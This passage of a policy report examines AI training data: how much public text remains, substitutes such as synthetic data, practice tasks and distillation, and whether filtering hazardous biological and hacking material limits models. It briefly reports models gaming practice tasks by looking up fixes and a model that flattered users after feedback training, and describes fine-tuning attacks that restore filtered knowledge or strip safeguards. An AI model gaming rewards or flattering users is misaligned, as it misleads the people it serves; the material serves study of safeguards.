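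Better data reduced the computation needed much more than better models did. With the 2025 data, a model needed a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score as with the 2019 data. Six years of improvements to the models cut the computation by a factor of 3.7. At this scale, a developer forced back to a 2019 corpus would need about twelve times as many chips to compensate.

However, the experiment replaced whole corpora, and the newer ones are larger as well as better chosen. Much of the gain came from developers selecting pages well, a skill they would keep even if owners withheld a tenth or even half of the web. Patel and Han also warn that large models may benefit less from selection. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything. Strict selection can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model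 has to train on it dozens of times.

If large models need volume more than quality, withholding only the best sources might not work, because a developer could replace a newspaper archive with a greater quantity of ordinary pages. The total amount of text would then matter more, and so would the forecast that developers would run out of it.

### How much public text is left

The forecast that Hausenloy and colleagues cite is a 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for text quality and for training on the same text more than once. If the trends of the time continued, they expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

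The first year of that period is now almost over. The largest corpora that developers have described in detail hold 15 to 33 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, which is about a tenth of the central estimate or less. Leading American companies don't publish the size of their corpora, which may be much larger. Patel and Han write that developers train frontier models on up to a hundred times as many tokens as the 2022 rule recommends, to keep the models small and cheap to run.

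By a rough projection, the text would run out around 2030, still within the forecast's range. The best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute would take a developer from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens to 330 trillion, slightly more than the estimated stock. That increase would take a little over three years if compute kept doubling every six months, as it did until early 2023. A different starting point or a slower trend would move the date by years.

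The web also keeps growing. The K2 Team's cleaned web documents averaged about 870 tokens each. At that length, the 0.7 billion page addresses new to Common Crawl in August 2026 would hold about 0.6 trillion tokens. A year of similar crawls would add around 7 trillion, a fifth of DeepSeek's corpus, before deduplication. Many of those pages are old ones the crawler had not visited before, and a growing share of new ones contain text that models wrote.

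How much text is available depends on how selective a developer is. The K2 Team's highest quality tier held only about 1 trillion tokens of web text. A developer who used only text of that quality would already be running short, but using every web page would put off the shortage for years.

### Evidence from pretraining loss in 2026

In early 2025 many observers thought pretraining had stalled. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that it might be "hitting a wall", with companies turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. A shortage of text was one possible reason for a stall.

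OpenAI supplied the first direct evidence from a leading developer in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Pachocki wants developers to share this measure and use it to set common safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-4 typically assigned the right token a probability of 40 percent, and the newer model 47 percent. These losses are far below those in the worked example because the test text and tokens are different, so the two sets can't be compared.

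METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The second line is based on less than a year of releases. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) then plotted the loss of Anthropic's models, which has also fallen over time.

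OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat for a while, then dropped sharply in early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If text had been the main obstacle, the loss should have stayed flat or fallen ever more slowly, and nobody has suggested that a large new supply of human writing appeared when it dropped. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to have established it. If it is right, the flat years were due to engineering and are weak evidence about the supply of text.

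The drop itself is open to doubt. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, so the figures measure how well the models predict code and might not reflect a shortage of books or journalism at all. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the things developers adjust, and raising it would probably lower the loss on this test even with no new text. Mowshowitz reports doubts about whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small.

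OpenAI did not publish how many tokens it trained each model on or how much computation it used. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the loss fell because of more text, better text, larger models or better methods. The evidence makes it unlikely that leading developers have run out of data, counting the synthetic data they produce. It shows much less about what would happen if owners withheld their text, because OpenAI achieved these losses while it could still collect text from most of the public web.

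Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from practice tasks in post-training. Kaplan makes a related point about safety limits, since pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. A government that restricted web text would act mainly on pretraining, and a developer could respond by putting more effort into the later stages, which need far less text from other people.

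### From small models to the frontier

The experiments that withhold text are far smaller than frontier training runs. The table compares their training computation, estimated with the European Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token. The last row is the run used earlier to compare a corpus with a cluster of chips.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
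| Patel and Han, largest runs | varied | varied | 10^19 |
| Fan and colleagues, trained from scratch | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10^20 |
| Fan and colleagues, further training | 1.5 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Kandpal and colleagues, longer run | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Earlier example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Even the largest experiment used about one seventy-fifth of the computation in that example, and withholding text could have a larger or smaller effect at greater scale. A larger model can hold more rare facts, so it may lose more when a specialist publisher refuses access. The medical pages that mattered only to the better-trained model suggest this. But a larger model is also better at learning a fact from a single mention on an obscure page, so it could make up for a missing source with whatever copies remain.

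The small models also took easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and common sense. Developers now sell models that carry out long tasks in software, law and research, and a two-point difference on a medical quiz doesn't show how much worse such a model would do that work. None of the experiments withheld text from post-training, which uses so little data that losing one good source could matter more, though that source could also be easier to replace.

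A decisive test would be to train the same large model twice, with and without a particular body of text. At the cloud prices assumed earlier, two runs of the 70-billion-parameter example would cost about $50 million, which is too much for a university but affordable for a leading developer. No developer is known to have published such a test. A developer being sued for copyright infringement has a reason not to publish one, because a large difference in performance between the two models would help the copyright owners show what their work was worth.

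## What developers can use in place of withheld data

A developer that loses access to some text can generate training data with its own models, have those models practise on tasks, pay experts to write new text, learn from its users, or train on the answers of a competitor's model. These substitutes replace different parts of what collected text provides, and most depend on someone other than the writer or publisher who withheld the text.

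### Synthetic data

Developers make synthetic data by prompting a model to rewrite a web page as a textbook passage, to write questions and answers about it, or to invent a problem and solve it. They then throw out the failures. A program can run generated code to see whether it works, or compare a calculation with a known answer. Essays can't be checked this way, so developers usually have a second model score them, and that model's accuracy limits how well the filtering works.

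The K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens show that developers can make such text in bulk. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024, is better evidence that synthetic text can substitute for collected text. About 40 percent of the tokens in its pretraining mix were synthetic. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as its teacher, on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, but was much worse at recalling obscure facts, as small models usually are. Rewriting also cannot add information that the sources lack, such as yesterday's news or the contents of a hospital archive that the model was never trained on.

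Developers make synthetic data in private, so no outsider controls it. But making it takes compute, so replacing collected text with it makes a developer more dependent on chips. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore use 1.4 × 10^24 operations to write 10 trillion tokens, a little over a fifth of what the earlier 15-trillion-token training run used. To keep 10 trillion tokens after discarding all but the best tenth, the model would have to write 100 trillion. That would take 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the training run and enough to cross the EU's threshold.

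### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

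A simple case shows how the errors build up. Suppose a researcher estimates the average height in a country by measuring 100 people. If heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the sample average will typically be wrong by 7/√100, or 0.7 centimetres. The researcher then discards the measurements, invents 100 heights with the same spread around that average, averages those, and repeats the process. Each round adds a new error of about 0.7 centimetres. Because the errors partly cancel, the typical error after 100 rounds is 0.7 × √100, or 7 centimetres.

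If the researcher keeps all the measurements and all the invented heights, the new batch in the tenth round is a tenth of the total, so it moves the average a tenth as much. The typical error after 100 rounds is 0.7 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/10,000), or about 0.9 centimetres, and it never grows beyond that however long the process runs.

Language models are far more complicated, but the same distinction matters for them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable if synthetic samples fully replace real data in each generation, and argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes this. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that a model's error levelled off at a fairly low value when researchers added synthetic data to the old data instead of replacing it. According to *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), the share of real data does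 not have to stay above a fixed minimum. In the height example, that share has fallen to 1 percent by the hundredth round, and the error is still stable.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that the damage generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share is almost zero, and that larger models are damaged more when the synthetic data differs significantly from real data. Part of the disagreement comes from the paper's baseline, which is an equally large set of real data, so every synthetic example takes the place of a real one. By that standard, the researcher who kept everything also did badly, because 10,000 real measurements would have cut the typical error to 0.07 centimetres.

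A developer with a large archive of human writing can therefore avoid runaway collapse even if every owner refuses access from now on, because it keeps what it has already collected. Fresh human data would still help. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) models a developer that collects some new real data in each round, and finds that performance falls once the amount of synthetic data passes a threshold. These mathematical models leave out most of the checking that developers do. For example, a program that rejects wrong answers adds information that the AI model did not have, and the height example includes no such check.

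### Scored practice tasks

A task that a model practises on in post-training needs an instruction, a way to score the result (such as a software project's own tests), and a place for the model to work, which developers call an environment. The environment may be a copy of the project or an imitation of Excel or Airbnb.

Practice on tasks gave OpenAI's o3 much of its lead over GPT-4o. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at task vendors and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They found that demand for practice tasks had spread from mathematics and coding to office work such as filing expense reports. Practice works best where someone can check the result. The gains may not carry over well to other kinds of work, since one vendor's founder told them that skill in mathematics did little for other abilities.

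Good tasks are hard to make because training works by comparing attempts, so the model learns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted a model to pass at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one would drop a task once the pass rate reached about 70 percent. Developers therefore have to keep replacing tasks as their models improve. Task builders must also prevent cheating. A model asked to fix a bug may look up the repair in the project's later history, and rewarding this teaches it to search for answers instead of writing code. Interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

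Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by the vendor Mechanize, estimates that the computing used on each task costs more. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, the computing costs $480. Mechanize assumes that a developer will use the task five times, which brings the total to $2,400. The company sells expensive tasks and has an interest in this conclusion, but total spending also suggests that computing costs more than tasks. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while projections put OpenAI's research computing for 2026 at around $19 billion.

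Owners of websites and software have little power to withhold this kind of data. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, but developers can train their models on an imitation shop. According to SemiAnalysis, an imitation website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which it can reuse for later models. Task vendors have a little more power, but many companies sell tasks, and developers increasingly build their own. A rival could buy exclusive rights to a set of tasks, at four to five times the ordinary price. Rules that make data vendors check their customers would not cover anything developers build themselves.

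### Paid experts and Scale AI

Developers also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write model answers, compare a model's responses, or list what a good response should contain. Experts can supply knowledge that a publisher has withheld, but not in the same volume. Suppose a developer spent $60 million, about what Google reportedly pays Reddit each year, on experts who charge $100 and write 500 words an hour. It would get 300 million words, or about 400 million tokens. That is roughly 0.1% of the examples the K2 Team used in post-training, so expert writing makes sense only for small, carefully chosen datasets.

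Two companies led this business in 2024: Surge AI, which Reuters reported earned more than $1 billion that year, and Scale AI, which it reported earned about $870 million. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49 percent stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's projects could reveal what its customers were trying to teach their models, and its largest shareholder was now one of their competitors. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, intended to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. In July Scale cut about 200 jobs, 14 percent of its staff.

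Google and OpenAI released new flagship models later that year. The episode shows that large customers could leave a leading vendor quickly. It does not show what would happen if every vendor refused a developer at once, because Google and OpenAI kept the data they had already bought from Scale. Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake sell similar services and, according to Barber and Denain, now sell practice tasks too. Most of the experts are contractors who can move to another vendor.

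### Users' own interactions

A company with many users collects data that no vendor sells. Its logs record what people ask for, which answers they accept and where the model fails. A talk at the AI Engineer conference in 2025 described how a developer can draw training tasks from a live stream of requests to its product. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did something similar with a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and received more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained the model on whether people accepted its suggestions, and reported in September 2025 that the new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

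Usage data can rival a pretraining corpus in volume. In one week of September 2026, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used 14.7 trillion tokens on a single Tencent model (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on about as many tokens. But usage counts include documents that models read repeatedly, and a developer can learn only from requests that it handles itself and has permission to keep. Business contracts often forbid training on customers' data.

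Training on user feedback can also produce unwanted behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model flattered them. The company attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Interaction data accumulates as people use a product, so competitors cannot copy it from the web and new companies do not have it. The company that runs the product has most of the control over this data. Users can often opt out, but one person's refusal makes no difference to a developer with millions of other users. Privacy regulators have more influence because they can deal with one identifiable company that holds the records.

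### Distillation and its limits

A developer can also train on answers from another company's stronger model. Here the leading developers are the data owners, and like publishers, they want customers to read the answers but not train on them. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Like ProCD's licence, these terms bind only people who accept them.

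Reuters examined more than 300 papers, patents and company documents from China to see how developers there use American models. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it indefinitely. They also warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

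Distillation transfers selected skills well but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. A developer also needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it.

### The 2026 allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

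| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and scores for other models' answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer use |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it traced the campaigns through technical records, in some cases with help from other companies. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that distils a model has to collect new data whenever the original improves, which gives the owner of the strongest model another chance to refuse access.

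At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens. That is about a quarter of the K2 Team's post-training examples, but only 0.24 percent of the corpus DeepSeek used to pretrain the larger V4 model. The answers could therefore replace a good deal of expensive post-training data but almost none of the web text.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some credited the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later mentioned one case of illicit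 distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, which is consistent with the accusation but doesn't show how much Kimi K3 owed to distillation.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused three more companies, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The advisory offers little public evidence, and part of it cannot be right. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released later.

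China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li, in the state newspaper *Global Times*, report its argument that distillation is common everywhere and that Washington applies a double standard, since American companies have distilled Chinese models too. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The comparison is partly fair, because Anthropic also relied on a right to learn from other people's work. But Alsup objected to how Anthropic acquired the pirated books, and Anthropic likewise objects to the fraudulent accounts as well as to the training.

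How much the Chinese developers gained from distillation is still in dispute. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company.

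### Efforts to stop distillation

The White House responded with a memorandum in April 2026, promising to share intelligence with American developers and to consider ways of holding foreign companies accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill that would require the government to publish a list of offenders and would authorise, but not require, sanctions against them. An interagency panel had also approved a stronger measure, adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but in June the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

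Developers look for unusual patterns of use, close accounts and verify some customers' identities. The September advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers too. Developers would catch more distillers if they compared records, but Just Security notes that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

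The best evidence that these defences work is the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that was planned for release in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. This is one anonymous account, and the safeguards were only part of the cause. Z.AI still released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, in November. New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay GLM-5.5 further.

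### Who gains control

When developers use substitutes, much of the control over data passes from the people who wrote the original text to others. Vendors gain little of it, because developers can replace them or build the same thing in-house. Companies with many users and the owners of the strongest models gain more, and a government can find them much more easily than the 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's archive.

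The companies that hold these substitutes are largely the same ones a government would want to slow. OpenAI can deny competitors its users' conversations and its models' answers, but it has no reason not to train on them itself. Limits on distillation can hold back developers that are behind, which protects the leader's position. To slow the leader by limiting these substitutes, a government would have to restrict what a company does on its own computers with data it already holds.

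## Whether removing hazardous material limits what models can do

Data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training, also restricts how a company uses data it already holds, but it has a narrower aim than slowing the company down. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed more than 8 percent of the documents from a corpus, and their models still did about as well on general tests. Filtering of this kind would not slow general progress, but its advocates claim that it can keep particular dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon, out of a model that is otherwise as good as its rivals.

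Whether removing hazardous material from training data limits what a model can do matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and watch for misuse. Once someone downloads a model, the developer cannot recall the copy, and the user can remove its safeguards, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat. But the user would still have to teach the model any dangerous material it had never learned.

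### How a filter works

Most filters start with checks that take little compute and move on to ones that take more. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, began with keywords. They had a language model read 15,231 research papers related to biological weapons risks and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, which produced a list of 6,178. The screen flagged documents that contained at least two of these terms. Out of 410 million web documents, it flagged 8.42 percent, or about 35 million.

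In the second stage, a classifier, which is a small model trained to sort text into categories, gives each flagged document a probability of being hazardous. The developer chooses the cut-off above which documents are removed. At 50 percent, the classifier removed only 0.94 percent of the web documents and cleared almost nine in ten of those the keywords had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the cut-off at about 1 percent for one of their datasets.

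A stricter cut-off misses less hazardous text but removes more harmless text. On a test collection in which about a third of the documents were hazardous, the keyword screen flagged 98 percent of the hazardous ones, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. Hazardous pages are much rarer on the web, so the share of flagged pages that are harmless is probably higher there.

Models can learn from even small amounts of text that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

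People can check only a sample of the flagged documents, because reading all 35 million at one minute each would take about 290 years of full-time work. Human experts mostly label examples to train classifiers and do spot checks. O'Brien and colleagues did not have people review the flagged documents. Filtering also gathers the most hazardous text into one collection, which they chose not to publish.

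### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion mixed web pages with scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of following instructions. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The strongly filtered model was trained only on documents that the keyword screen had not flagged. A third model had the same strict filter for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion the classifier could clear flagged documents. The team replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Every version of the filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

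The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless but cover subjects close to biological weapons, such as how viruses spread between mammals. Some can be answered without the relevant knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, and three other models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. The team removed those questions. In a second version of the test, the model judged how likely each answer was without seeing the others.

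| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Strong filter, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard questions, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General academic knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the hazard questions. Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing on the second version and about half on the multiple-choice version. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at spotting plausible answers. The unfiltered model was also weak by current standards, so the experiment measured how well filtering removes textbook knowledge, which falls well short of the ability to build a weapon.

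The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for a further 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with such safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the hazardous knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training safeguard.

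O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very much. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $190 at the cloud price assumed earlier. Good data is harder to get, since the hazard test and the papers behind it cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and a collection of truly dangerous instructions might cost more. Filtering therefore works only while an attacker lacks the removed text, and an attacker who finds the same papers on the open web avoids much of that cost.

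The team also tried training the models on false information about the dangerous subjects. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' hazard scores, perhaps because the models still learned the vocabulary from the fake documents.

### Later results

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), published a few days after *Deep Ignorance*, reports an experiment from Anthropic. The researchers trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text lowered the score on hazard questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop in scores on general knowledge, code and prose. Since guessing scores 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. A lower cut-off could have removed more, but a strict filter began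 to damage knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that does well in tests may not work well on real data. One of their six methods, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each document, scored highest on test documents written by versions of the same model. When they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the trained model's hazard score rose slightly. Real web pages differ from model-written ones, and "harmful" is hard to define in a prompt.

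Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news article about farming may contain one sentence about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or drop the entire article. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with a thirtieth of the computation. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. They were slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects.

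The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models. But the filter weakened quickly when Rathi and Radford added random errors to the classifier's labels, which already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. They could compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduced the model's other abilities.

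A model can quickly relearn a subject that was filtered out of its training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters after removing the fifth of its corpus most related to medicine. It needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, less text than a typical novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They then added active suppression, adjusting the model once every 50 training steps to make its predictions of medical text worse. This raised the number of tokens needed about twentyfold, to 2.1 million, with little damage to the model's general abilities.

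These figures look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams measured different things. A model can improve its predictions of medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written, whereas answering the hazard questions requires specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's model was also much smaller. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only about 16 books, which an attacker could collect in an afternoon if they were public.

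Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small set of documents to help with a pathogen, while rudeness requires no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrower behaviours.

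Leading developers say little about what they filter. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that large companies could easily run filtering experiments but kept their pretraining secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

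### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most capable model with a published before-and-after comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026 as an open-weight model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

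Moonshot used its own test to measure the effect of the cuts. The model receives a program's source code, the working program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3.

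The version without the cuts gained 57 points over K3 and the released version gained 48, so the removed material accounted for about a sixth of the improvement. The rest came from training that Moonshot kept. Repairing software and attacking it both require reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it breaks, writing a test and trying again. A filter can remove documents about hacking, but it can't remove these shared skills without making the model worse at programming.

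The timing of the cuts probably mattered too. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which had already finished pretraining, so anything K3 had learned about security from the web stayed in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered their data from the start of pretraining. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, so it depends more on reasoning than on remembered facts.

The cut looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. The scores were close to the top of the scale, where a test distinguishes poorly between strong models, so harder tasks might have shown a wider gap.

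Moonshot wanted only to avoid advancing the hacking ability of freely available models. By its count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent. Moonshot's model would have exceeded that score without the cuts, but the released version stayed below it.

Moonshot could not rely on refusals to limit what its Kimi K3 model could do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 well behind leading American models at offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

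### Restricting dangerous biological data

Data controls may work better for biology than for hacking. A programmer can learn how a flaw works by reading the code, but researchers usually have to measure which mutations make a virus spread more easily.

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As a result, the model was no better than chance at predicting how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, although it still did well on human genes. This deprived vaccine designers, as well as any would-be attackers, of a useful tool, because both want to know which mutations help a virus escape the immune system.

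James Black and colleagues reversed the omission by further training the smaller version of Evo 2 on genomes from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral genomes it had not seen. It also gained some ability to pick out mutations that help the Covid-19 virus evade immunity, although that virus was not among the 110. This ability was weak, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the attack needed only sequences that are easy to obtain.

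A developer's filter protects little if the data stays public. In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would remain open. The upper levels would cover data that connects a virus's genetic sequence to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads between people. Only vetted researchers could use the most sensitive data, and only on secure computers. They could still train models on it for vaccine research, which a blanket filter would prevent.

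Much of the relevant data is already beyond control. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are allowed to keep live smallpox virus, but scientists published its genome in the 1990s. GISAID, the main database for influenza and Covid-19 sequences, requires users to identify themselves and forbids them to pass the data on, but it has a very large number of users.

Few institutions hold unpublished measurements of what happens when researchers alter a dangerous virus, and those that do can still refuse access to them. Producing the measurements requires high-containment laboratories, trained staff and official permission, and only a few dozen laboratories worldwide work at the highest containment level. Access tiers would have to take effect before the laboratories publish, which goes against the usual expectation that scientists share results.

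### Objections and replies

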